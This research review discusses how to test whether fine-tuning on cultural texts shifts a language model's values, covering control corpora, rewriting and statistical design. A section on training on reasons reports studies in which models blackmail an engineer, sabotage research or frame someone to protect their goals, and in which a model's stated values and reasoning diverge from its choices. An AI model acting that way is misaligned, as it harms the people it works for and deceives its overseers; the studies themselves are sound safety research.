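A surface habit can pass some of these tests. A solemn tone might persist through a lot of further training, and a model that has memorised a slogan will give the same reason every time. A shift that passes all four is hard to explain as a habit of wording or format, though a well-learned persona might also pass them. Stated values should also be tested separately from conduct, meaning what a model does when carrying out a task, because a model can pass the tests on one and fail them on the other.

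### Ratings, verdicts and games

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) address the first two checks in *Survey-to-Behavior*, where they fine-tuned three open models only on survey ratings. They wrote 594 short statements expressing 20 values, for example that honest communication builds trust, and had each model rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivated it. In each run they trained the model to give the statements for one value a low rating and to keep its original ratings for the rest. A control model went through the same training with all its original ratings. The training data for the two models therefore differed only in some of the ratings, a cleaner comparison than most cultural fine-tunes have. Neither register nor the effect of extra training can explain a gap between the two models.

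On statements held out of training, ratings for the chosen value fell by about two points on average, while ratings for other values moved by about 0.2 or less. This is a mild form of rewording, because the new statements came with the same rating question.

For a less familiar task, Nie and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had just got out of debt and refused a friend a large loan. A model should side with the poster if it places a high value on personal security, and with the friend if it places a low value on it. The probabilities of the verdicts moved in the expected direction by an average of 11.4 percentage points in Qwen3, 2.9 in Llama 3.1 and 0.9 in Falcon3.

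Results for single values show that ratings and verdicts are only loosely connected. The first figure in each cell below is the fall in the survey rating, in points. The second is how far the Reddit verdicts moved in the expected direction, in percentage points, and is negative if they moved the opposite way.

| Value lowered | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | 2.12 / 5.4 | 1.54 / 16.4 | 1.74 / 1.3 |
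| Concern for all people | 1.32 / 5.2 | 1.24 / 32.6 | 1.23 / 6.1 |
| Personal security | 1.80 / 5.3 | 1.32 / 34.4 | 2.23 / −6.4 |
| Following rules | 2.17 / 0.0 | 2.11 / −0.5 | 2.13 / −1.3 |
| Conformity with others | 0.44 / −1.5 | 1.25 / −7.2 | 0.02 / 0.4 |

Ratings for following rules fell by more than two points in all three models, but no model's judgments of quarrels about rules shifted in the expected direction. The change in dependability did carry over because, as Nie and colleagues explain, the training statements were about keeping promises to friends and the Reddit posts were often about broken promises. So transfer was most consistent where the new task resembled the old one. Tradition, the value closest to a Confucian corpus, came up in only 31 posts, too few to conclude much.

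A Reddit verdict is still a stated judgement, so to get closer to conduct, Nie and colleagues had the models play 134 text adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, which records how often a player seeks power, breaks moral rules or harms other characters. Scores are relative to a player who chooses at random, which is set at 100. Qwen3 was trained on a profile with several ratings changed at once, meant to reduce its power-seeking. Its score fell from 128 to 102 on power-seeking and from 194 to 102 on harm, while its score for moral violations stayed at 97. It also earned slightly more points in the games than before, so it had not simply begun to play at random.

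The result for Llama 3.1 is harder to interpret. A profile that favoured power and achievement raised its power-seeking from 94 to 101, its harm from 96 to 102 and its moral violations from 89 to 99. Nie and colleagues take this as the intended shift in behaviour. But the game score fell from 114 to 107, and all four figures moved towards 100 or just past it. More haphazard play would also produce this pattern. Falcon3 hardly changed under any profile.

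### Endorsing a rule without following it

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest difference between a model's stated values and its conduct. Midtraining means training a base model on a large set of documents before instruction tuning, in the hope that their principles will guide what it learns later. The researchers invented a world in which the model sends out trading ships. One version of the model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a Charter of fair rules, another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control on the same amount of unrelated text. The setting was fictional, so the models could not already have learned opinions about the Charter.

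After instruction tuning, the researchers trained each model on 8,192 dispatch decisions in which the Charter and profit led to the same choice, then tested it on cases where the two conflicted. The Charter model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92 per cent of the time. So the midtraining documents had determined what the models learned from the ambiguous examples, as advocates of midtraining hope.

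Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The Charter model then followed the Charter 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, however, the Charter model's answers barely changed. It could still recite the clauses, and it still expressed a preference for following rules over making money about as often as before, so a questionnaire would not have detected the change in its behaviour.

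The Charter model's stated reasons also diverged from its choices. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, and let the model write out its reasoning before choosing. The Charter model often used the Charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the documents, but then picked the profitable crew.

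The documents also did not reliably teach rules that no later example demonstrated. The Charter had seven clauses, and fine-tuning examples covered five. On the other two, Charter documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two clauses with descriptions. Commentaries that praise filial duty in general terms are mostly description, so they may also teach less than demonstrations would, although the experiment did not test culture. Baines and colleagues warn that their training may not match what the leading companies do.

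### Training on reasons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had better results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test in which a model acting on its own in a fictional office can blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to protect its goals. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model declining such opportunities. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, although the examples closely resembled the test. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

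A quite different training set of 3 million tokens did as well on the test as the much larger sets of near-copies, and it produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, but the model is never in the dilemma and takes no action. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can reduce misbehaviour on the test without reducing it elsewhere. Held-out World Values Survey questions carry the same risk.

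The experiments do not establish that reasons work better than examples, because they do not separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the prose quality. In the last step of making the advice conversations, Claude rewrote every response to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The rewriting changed both what the responses argued and how they were worded.

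Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI characters. With a large enough set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target situations like those in the test. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories mattered, and suggest that any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

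Models gave different answers depending on whether a question was worded as "what do you think" or "what does Claude think", and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and stronger model. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as the model not fully taking on the Claude persona. A change in the beliefs a model attributes to Claude is not quite the same as a change in the beliefs it states as its own, so the Confucian association would have to ask its model both questions.

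### What further training leaves

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study of animal compassion shows why the fourth check matters. They trained one model on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as a normal part of competent decision-making and never told the reader to care. They trained another on questions with compassionate answers, in the usual instruction-tuning format. Although the two training sets had similar content, the model trained on documents scored 77 per cent on ANIMA and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40 per cent.

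The gap between the two models is limited evidence. The first model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from about 0.19 million, because instruction tuning trains only on the answers, which were short. Brazilek and Tidmarsh accept that they compared two whole training procedures, not two formats. They also developed ANIMA alongside the experiments, so its questions may suit the method. The documents also described empathy for other species as something well-trained AI systems develop on their own. The model may have learned that AI assistants talk this way, which would make the result partly an effect of persona.

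They then fine-tuned both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7, and the advantage had gone. The weaker model had gained more than ten points from this training, so ordinary instruction data can evidently move the score on this benchmark by that much.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, report that the benefits of the constitution documents survived fine-tuning on generic conversations and then reinforcement learning, during which the models kept improving. But the reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at making the models harmless, so it reinforced what the documents taught. Baines and colleagues trained against their documents with 164 examples, and the effect on conduct largely disappeared. How long a taught value lasts seems to depend heavily on whether later training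 agrees with it. If a developer later updated a community model for customer service, that training would not reinforce the values the model had been taught.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a more pessimistic general account. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data, and the most obvious one, thousands of examples of good behaviour in situations like the test, was among those that did badly. They found the better versions because they kept testing on tasks unlike the training data.

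## Control texts that separate content from register

Testing on unfamiliar tasks shows how far a change in a model extends, but not which property of the training text caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to train other models on control corpora. A control corpus is a different set of texts used in an otherwise identical fine-tune, with the same starting model, number of tokens, learning rate and number of passes through the text. If the Confucian model names obedience more often than a model trained on a control corpus, nothing the two corpora share can explain the gap. Which explanations a control can rule out therefore depends on what it shares with the cultural corpus.

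The research group in the opening case could make seven comparisons.

| Comparison | In the Confucian case | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | The chat model before fine-tuning | The model already gave these answers |
| Neutral discursive text | Plain essays of equal length | Any further training would do it |
| Same genre, other culture | Victorian moral treatises | Any moral prose would do it |
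| Same values, plain exposition | The commentaries' advice in modern prose | The old register is needed |
| Same register, opposed values | Commentary-style prose against obedience | The register alone would do it |
| Shuffled text | The commentaries' words in random order | Word frequency alone would do it |
| Translation | Another translator's version | One translator's wording did it |

### What each control leaves open

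Comparing a fine-tuned model with the untouched model shows little beyond whether the answers changed, and can even give the wrong size for a text's effect. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate LoRA add-on for each of 150 Wikipedia articles, using the article and some questions about it. They then tested recall by having the model fill in blanks in sentences that stated facts from the article. On a scale from 0 to 1, these add-ons scored 0.094 higher than the untouched model, while add-ons trained on the questions without the article scored 0.132 lower. The articles' effect was therefore 0.226 when measured against models that had the same training without them, more than twice the 0.094 measured against the untouched model.

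Researchers also have to score the untouched model the same way as the others. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output on a set of arithmetic problems, and accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566. If fine-tuning changes how a model lays out its answers, a rule like this can make the new layout look like a change of opinion.

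Comparison with a model fine-tuned on neutral expository prose, which discusses a subject without taking a position on values, controls for the effect of fine-tuning itself. The two corpora should contain the same number of tokens that the model learns from, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh's two training sets did not. Even with equal token counts, the models may learn different amounts, because modern essays are easier to predict than archaic commentary and so change the model less. Researchers can check this by comparing how much each model improved at predicting unseen passages from its own corpus.

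Training on neutral text can also change a model's answers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions from one belief about the self, such as being worthy or being incapable, and used emotionally neutral replies to the same events as a control. In three models, the neutral replies alone raised the share of answers expressing worthiness by 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points. Replies written from that belief added another 5.0 to 16.7 points, so a comparison with the original model would have greatly overstated the effect of the belief.

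The neutral text should also share the cultural corpus's topic. If it consists of essays on household budgets, a model trained on the cultural corpus might favor obedience more simply because that corpus discusses parents and children. Balanced essays on what different societies expect of children would rule that out. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion in the corpus, so a few approving sentences in a supposedly neutral text may have a disproportionate effect.

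Fine-tuning on moral prose from another culture tests whether the effect depends on the text being Confucian. If Victorian treatises raise the obedience score less than the Confucian commentaries do, something specific to the commentaries explains the difference. If they raise it equally, the cause could be either the sermonising tone or the content, since many Victorian authors also wanted children to be obedient. The control works better for values on which the two traditions disagree, such as how long a son should mourn his father.

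Fine-tuning on a plain exposition of the same values shows whether they have an effect without the old register. If the effect is smaller than the original text's, either the register contributes something or the rewriting lost part of the message, such as the prestige that the falcon gives the Arabic proverb.

Prose in the same register with opposed values is the hardest test for a claim about values, since a model that had absorbed only the sound of the commentaries would move the same way after both. Wu and colleagues used this logic. Their six training sets covered three negative beliefs and the three positive opposites, and all six answered the same events under the same instructions. They worked out what each explanation predicts for kinds of question that the models had not trained on:

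- If a model has only learned to associate certain wordings, its answers will change in no particular direction.
- If it has picked up a gloomy or cheerful register, all the beliefs of that tone will rise together.
- If it has acquired the belief, that belief will rise more than the others of the same tone.

The results mostly fit the third prediction. In ten models, the trained belief gained 14 to 24 points on kinds of question not used in training. It made up 46 to 52 per cent of the answers that shared its tone, compared with 33 per cent under an even split. Wording still mattered, because in one of the models the third of answers most similar to the training text gained 39 points, while the least similar third gained 15. The study concerned beliefs about the self, so it can serve as a model for the design, but it isn't evidence about culture.

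Researchers usually have to write control texts that keep a tradition's register but reverse its values. Few Confucian commentators, for example, urged children to ignore their parents. The new text may differ from the originals in quality and period as well as in stance. Researchers can also build such pairs sentence by sentence, as *Assert, don't describe* (2026) did with 100 matched pairs for each of several linguistic features.

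Shuffling the words of the commentaries preserves word frequencies but destroys almost everything else. If the shuffled text raises the obedience score as much as the original, word frequency is enough to explain the rise. A smaller rise is hard to interpret, because shuffling also destroys the register, and training on scrambled text may damage the model's ability to answer at all. Shuffling the order of the sentences instead keeps the register and each sentence's stance, and removes only the argument that connects them.

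Translations vary the wording without requiring new text. The seven English Bibles in *Style or Content?*, for example, are divided into matching chunks of consecutive verses. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on an archaic version and another on a modern one. If the two copies answer alike, a single translator's wording did not cause their answers. Register still might have, because both versions are scripture, full of commands and parables. Translating into another language changes the words more thoroughly, but the model may then answer differently depending on the language of the questionnaire.

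Researchers who train only on the passages they consider most typical also need a control trained on a random selection from the same source. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and expected the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning to work better than others. Models trained on these examples scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for models trained on the same number of random examples.

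### Rewriting with a language model

A language model is the cheapest way to get a plain version of a cultural corpus. Pulici and colleagues made one of their Wikipedia articles with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their prompt is a practical starting point. It told the model to

- keep all factual content, including names, dates, quantities, causes, definitions and examples;
- write plain declarative sentences, without rhetorical questions, vivid metaphors or flourishes;
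- remove the source's stock phrases, such as the formula that opens a Wikipedia article;
- stay within 20 per cent of the original length;
- add no claims;
- write continuous prose without headings or bullet points;
- use the simple present for general facts and the simple past for historical events.

Add-ons trained on the rewritten articles scored 0.097 higher on recall than the untouched model, and those trained on the originals scored 0.094 higher. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two ran from −0.042 to +0.037, so the rewriting removed few or no learnable facts.

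A corpus chosen for its values needs a different prompt. The content it preserves has to include judgements about who owes what to whom, how strongly and why, while the stock phrases it removes would be ones like "The Master said". The rule about declarative sentences needs the most care because it turns commands into statements. "Serve your parents" could become "Children must serve their parents", which keeps the obligation, or "Confucians value service to parents", which only reports it. Researchers need the first version if they want the corpus to keep the values, and the second if they don't.

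Pulici and colleagues checked Claude's output by searching the source for matching strings. String matching can't verify what judgement a passage expresses, so researchers need readers who don't know the intended one. Wu and colleagues had nine clinically trained raters sort 576 test replies into the six beliefs without seeing the intended labels. The raters chose the intended belief 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. A similar panel could judge which view each rewritten passage favours and whether it still sounds like a commentary.

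Such checks matter because a model asked to change only the style often changes the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars and asked for edits ranging from a general revision to minimal changes. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model asked only to fix the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the point. The students' own revisions had shifted their essays slightly in many directions, while the models' edits caused larger shifts, mostly in the same direction.

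In a second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Nearly 70 per cent more essays stayed neutral when the writer had relied heavily on a model. Participants chose how much to rely on it, so some of the difference may come from who they were. But if a rewriting model does soften opinions, the plain version of the commentaries would recommend obedience less firmly than the original. Researchers would then mistake the effect of the firmer recommendations for an effect of the old register.

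Rewriting may damage stories in a different way. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when three models rewrote personal narratives, all 13 linguistic markers it measured shifted in the same direction. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the shift smaller but did not change its direction. The rewritten narratives had fewer causal connectives, more abstraction and a more distant narrator. A folktale rewritten this way could lose the "because" that links the son's dutifulness to his prosperity, and that link may contain the moral.

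A rewriter may also pass on its own values. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, give this as a reason for not training on text that another model has rephrased. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, showed that this can happen even when the paraphrases are accurate. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. Another model removed unfaithful paraphrases, and they then fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining ones.

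That copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases the same model wrote without the instruction. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the gain was still 18.1 points. Eagles gained 11.1 points, elephants and wolves gained between 2 and 3, and owls did not gain significantly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) passed on a preference for tigers in the same way in Llama 3.1 8B.

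Gisler and colleagues used copies of one model as the paraphraser and the student, and they describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. Animal preferences may also be easier to move than moral views. Until someone tests whether values transfer this way, a cautious researcher would use a paraphraser from a different model family than the student. The researcher would also avoid asking the paraphraser to write as a Confucian scholar, because the preference that spread in the experiment came from the paraphraser's instructions. The researcher would not be able to detect this problem by reading the paraphrases.

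One remedy is to put every text through the rewriter. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied how much one attribute, such as positive sentiment, affects the scores that reward models give chatbot answers during training. They had a model rewrite each answer with the sentiment reversed, but it also corrected typing errors, and these corrections also changed the scores. So they had the model rewrite the result again to restore the original sentiment, and compared the two rewritten versions, since both were free of the errors.

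For the Confucian corpus, the group would have a model rewrite the commentaries in plain prose, then rewrite that prose in commentary style, and train on those two versions. Reber and colleagues prove that their method gives the right answer if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the outcome. A model that softens stern advice when it writes plain prose, but not when it writes in commentary style, breaks the first condition. The second version is also only an imitation of the commentaries, so the group should train on the originals as well.

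### Content and register as separate treatments

Statisticians call the thing whose effect they study a treatment, whether it is a drug or a text. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a lecturer who wants a course description that attracts more students. The effect of one exact paragraph compared with another is nearly impossible to estimate, because almost no paragraph recurs. The estimate would also be useless, because nobody wants every course to have the same description. The lecturer needs to know which features of a description raise enrolment.

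A text's content is the part that has to stay fixed, and its style is the part a writer may change. Which features count as content depends on the purpose. Many researchers count sentiment as style, but Wibisono and Wang point out that turning a positive review into a negative one changes what it says, so sentiment can reasonably count as content. In a study of whether a text's values affect a model, stance counts as content, even though a program that measures style might respond to it.

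Let Y(v, r) be the score of a model fine-tuned on a corpus with value content v and register r, where v is 1 if the corpus contains the culture's values and 0 if it does not, and r is 1 for the cultural register and 0 for the neutral one. The effect of content within a register is the average of Y(1, r) − Y(0, r) over many training runs. The effect of register with content held fixed is the average of Y(v, 1) − Y(v, 0). Researchers have to estimate these averages from separate groups of models because no single model can be trained on both of the corpora being compared from the same starting point.

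The method assumes that any content could in principle occur in any style. Wibisono and Wang note that separating sentiment from subject would be hard or impossible if all positive reviews were about food and all negative ones about drinks. A collection in which every archaic text praises obedience and every modern one praises independence has the same problem. It lacks archaic texts that praise independence and modern texts that praise obedience, so researchers have to write them.

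Researchers still need control texts when they measure style by computer. Wibisono and Wang tested two published style embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture how a text is written. A simple predictor could tell from those numbers whether a review was about food or drink, with 97 and 96 per cent accuracy. A researcher who used such an embedding to find modern prose similar in style to the commentaries would therefore select partly by topic.

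### An invented two-by-two experiment

The numbers in this example are invented. A group measures how strongly a model favours obedience to parents on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model scores 40 before fine-tuning. The group prepares four corpora of equal length and fine-tunes five models on each corpus, using a different seed for each model. The table shows the average scores.

| | Neutral register | Commentary register |
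|---|---|---|
| Without the values | 46 | 49 |
| With the values | 52 | 58 |

The usual experiment would compare 58 with 40 and report a shift of 18 points. But training on neutral text without the values already raised the score by 6, so the shift net of neutral training is 12. The other two corpora allow the group to divide those 12 points:

content = [(52 − 46) + (58 − 49)] / 2 = 7.5

register = [(49 − 46) + (58 − 52)] / 2 = 4.5

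interaction = (58 − 49) − (52 − 46) = 3

The content figure is the average gain from adding the values, and the register figure is the average gain from using the commentary register. Adding the values gained 9 points in the commentary register but only 6 in the neutral one. The 3 extra points come from combining the values with the commentary register, and averaging splits them equally between content and register. Researchers with only the corpora that produced scores of 46, 52 and 58 would have credited 6 points each to content and register.

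Chance also affects these figures. Suppose the scores of models trained on the same corpus with different seeds have a standard deviation of 4. The average score of five such models then has a standard error of 4/√5, or about 1.8. The content and register effects each combine four of these averages at half weight, so their standard errors are also about 1.8. The interaction combines all four at full weight, so its standard error is about 3.6.

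With 20 models in four groups, a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.1 standard errors either way. The content effect lies between 3.7 and 11.3, so the values in the text did raise the score. The register effect lies between 0.7 and 8.3, so register probably contributed as well, but its effect could be trivial or larger than the content effect. The interaction lies between −4.6 and 10.6, a range too wide to show whether it is positive or negative. Measuring it as precisely as the other two would take four times as many models.

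The group cannot claim that content mattered more than register, because the difference between the two effects is 3 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. With more computing time, the group would do better to add a third row, with texts that argue against obedience, than to rank the two effects more precisely. The new row would show whether the model's answers move away from obedience when the texts argue against it, as well as toward obedience when the texts argue for it.

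### Asking in both registers

The experiment so far varies only the training text. The group should also write the test questions in two registers, plain modern English and the style of the commentaries, which makes a two-by-two-by-two design. If the scores in the table are averages over both kinds of question, the content effect of 7.5 could come from an effect of 7 on plain questions and 8 on archaic ones, which would mean that the answers follow the text's values in either register. It could also come from an effect of 0 on plain questions and 15 on archaic ones. The model would then express the commentaries' views only when the question sounds like a commentary, as it would if it had learned a persona or memorised passages. Most families who consult the association's model will ask in plain language, so they would see no content effect.

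This factor needs no extra training, because every model can answer both sets of questions. It is also easier to measure precisely. If a training run happens to produce a model that scores high on everything, both of its scores rise, and the effect mostly cancels when the group subtracts one from the other.

Wu and colleagues crossed training and testing in a similar way. They trained models on the same sentences, presented either as the model's own replies or as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and then asked about either the model or Sam. In three models, answers shifted 2.3 to 3.8 points more when the question was about whoever the sentences had been attributed to in training. The overall shifts were roughly 15 to 22 points, so most of what the models learned did not depend on who the sentences were attributed to.

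A model can score higher on a test because the test shares the format of its training text. Pulici and colleagues trained some add-ons on questions about one article paired with the text of an unrelated article. When tested without an article in the question format used in training, these add-ons scored 0.456, while add-ons trained with the right article scored 0.399. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, a format none of the add-ons had been trained on, the add-ons trained with unrelated articles did no better than the original model.

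### Seeds as the unit of replication

If each model answers 10,000 questions, sampling its answers adds only about half a point of random error to its score. A group that trains one model per corpus could then report a 3-point difference as highly significant. But with a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, two models trained on the same corpus would differ by 3 points or more about six times in ten. A reliable comparison therefore depends on training more models per corpus rather than asking more questions.

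Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five new corpora and interpreted small differences in scores before they retrained one configuration changing only the seed, which sets the add-on's starting values and the order of the training examples. Three seeds gave 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test, a standard deviation of 4.4 and a range of 7.7. Every effect they had interpreted was smaller than that range, and five of their written conclusions no longer held. The variation between seeds was roughly twice the error from having a limited number of test questions, which is what papers usually report.

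For comparing two groups of models, they give the number of seeds needed in each as

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the difference to detect. The constants give a 90 per cent chance of detection at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With their σ of 4.4, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 seeds per group, and one of 3.2 points needs about 40. They could not afford either. Three runs also give only a rough idea of σ, which could lie anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Two of their runs agreed closely and one was far lower, so seed variation may sometimes mean an occasional bad run, and researchers should publish the score of each run alongside the average.

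Other work has also found that results can depend on the random seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, reports that a slightly larger training set gave an apparent benefit that was significant over the test questions but disappeared with new seeds. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small Llama model trained on the same data scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

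The variation between fine-tunes is not always large. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes five fine-tunes, each on a fresh sample of training documents, with similar results. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation for their own model, corpus and test. Drawing new documents for each fine-tune is also good practice with rewritten corpora, because the rewriting model makes random choices and one batch may be unusually stern.

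A confidence interval should account for variation in both the test questions and the training runs. For one of Wu and colleagues' models, resampling only the test questions gave an interval for the shift of 18.6 to 27.4 points. Also resampling the model's six add-ons, one for each belief, widened the interval to 12.4 to 32.9 points.

### Showing that only the style changed

Suppose the invented experiment had found a content effect of 2 points instead of 7.5, with the same standard error of 1.8. The effect would not be statistically significant, but this would not show that fine-tuning changed only the model's style. The 95 per cent interval would run from about −1.8 to 5.8, so the data would also be compatible with an effect of 5 points. Singh notes that, in general, failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence, because a small enough experiment will detect nothing.

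An equivalence test takes a non-negligible effect as its null hypothesis. Before the experiment, the researchers set a margin, the largest effect they would regard as negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject effects above the margin and one to reject effects below minus the margin. Both tests reject at the 5 per cent level exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

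With five seeds per corpus, a 90 per cent interval for the content effect extends 3.1 points either side of the estimate. Even an estimate of zero would give an interval from −3.1 to 3.1, so a group using five seeds could never show that the effect is under 3 points. The group would need about 16 seeds per corpus, or 64 fine-tunes, for an 80 per cent chance of showing this when the true effect is zero. Six seeds per corpus would be enough to show that the effect is under 5 points, with the same chance of success.

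The margin needs a justification independent of the results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets it at 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality because that is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human judges. For survey answers, a group might use the typical gap between two random halves of one country's respondents. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin declared in advance.

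Even if nobody set an equivalence margin beforehand, the data can still rule out large effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes a margin calculated from the results to mean that effects at least that large are unlikely, not as proof of equivalence. It calls the result inconclusive when the margin is too wide to be useful.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. In public test records, Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right. Fine-tuning could similarly make a model favour obedience more and caring for elderly parents less without changing its average score. Anyone who claims that only the style changed should therefore show equivalence for each value separately. The same standard applies to the claim that register played no part.

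### A short checklist

1. List what each control shares with the cultural corpus, including topic, genre, language and number of tokens.
2. Train on texts with and without the values, in both registers, and keep the untouched model and the original corpus for reference.
3. Put all the rewritten texts through the same rewriter, from another model family and with no persona in its instructions.
4. Have readers who do not know the design judge the stance and register of a sample from each corpus.
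5. Ask the test questions in both registers, and in at least one format that the training did not use.
6. Train at least five models per corpus with different seeds, and calculate the errors from the spread between models.
7. Declare a margin before training if "only the style changed" is a possible conclusion.
8. Report the raw shift, the shift net of neutral training, and the content, register and interaction effects, each with its interval.

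## How much neutral text moves the scores

In the invented experiment, neutral training text raised an obedience score by 6 points out of 100. Real neutral text can move a model's answers much further. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, trained small chat models on film reviews, mathematics problems and other nonpolitical text. The models' scores on a political questionnaire shifted about as often as after training on political text, and Kamal and colleagues concluded that the content of the training text made no difference. Their figures support the finding about neutral text much better than they support that conclusion.

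### Film reviews, mathematics and the Political Compass

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 statements, such as "The most important thing for children to learn is to accept discipline". The respondent picks one of four answers to each, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The website converts the answers into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian. Both scores run from −10 to +10. The site does not publish the formula it uses.

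Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Gemma 3 4B) separately on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four ordinary language tasks. Including the original, each model had nine versions. They gave each version the quiz 80 times, using ten wordings of the instruction and eight combinations of the settings that control how the model picks words. Of the 2,880 runs, they discarded 187 in which a model failed to answer at least one statement, leaving 2,693. The failures came from fine-tuned models, so the remaining results may understate how much fine-tuning disrupted them.

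The scores depended strongly on the wording of the instruction but hardly at all on the settings that control how the model picks words. Even after accounting for wording, fine-tuning changed the average social score of all four models and the average economic score of all but Falcon. The table shows the share of the four tasks in which a fine-tuned model's average score differed significantly from the original model's.

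| Model | Social score, neutral text | Social score, political text | Economic score, neutral text | Economic score, political text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Llama | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Falcon | 100% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average across the table, neutral text shifted the scores in 81 per cent of cases and political text in 75 per cent. The table counts significant economic shifts for Llama after three neutral datasets, but the detailed results show them after all four. It also counts significant social shifts for Falcon after three political datasets, but the detailed results show them after two. Correcting the Llama count strengthens the case that neutral text moves the scores, and correcting the Falcon count only lowers the total for political text. The detailed results have no question-answering figures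 for Mistral, so its row is based on three tasks.

Kamal and colleagues then compared individual answers, holding the instruction and the settings fixed. After fine-tuning, 60 per cent of Mistral's answers differed, as did 42 per cent of Llama's, 33 per cent of Gemma's and 27 per cent of Falcon's. Models that have not been fine-tuned also give inconsistent answers, but probably much less often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time.

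For Llama, Kamal and colleagues broke these changes down by dataset. An annotator had marked whether agreeing with each statement leaned left or right, so the researchers could also tell which way an answer had moved.

| Task | Training text | Answers changed | Changes that went left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews (neutral) | 37% | 65% |
| Classification | News articles (political) | 44% | 46% |
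| Question answering | Mathematics (neutral) | 48% | 47% |
| Question answering | Political question sessions (political) | 46% | 73% |
| Conversation | General conversations (neutral) | 51% | 28% |
| Conversation | Conversations about politics (political) | 42% | 74% |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers (neutral) | 29% | 62% |
| Summarisation | Political news (political) | 38% | 55% |

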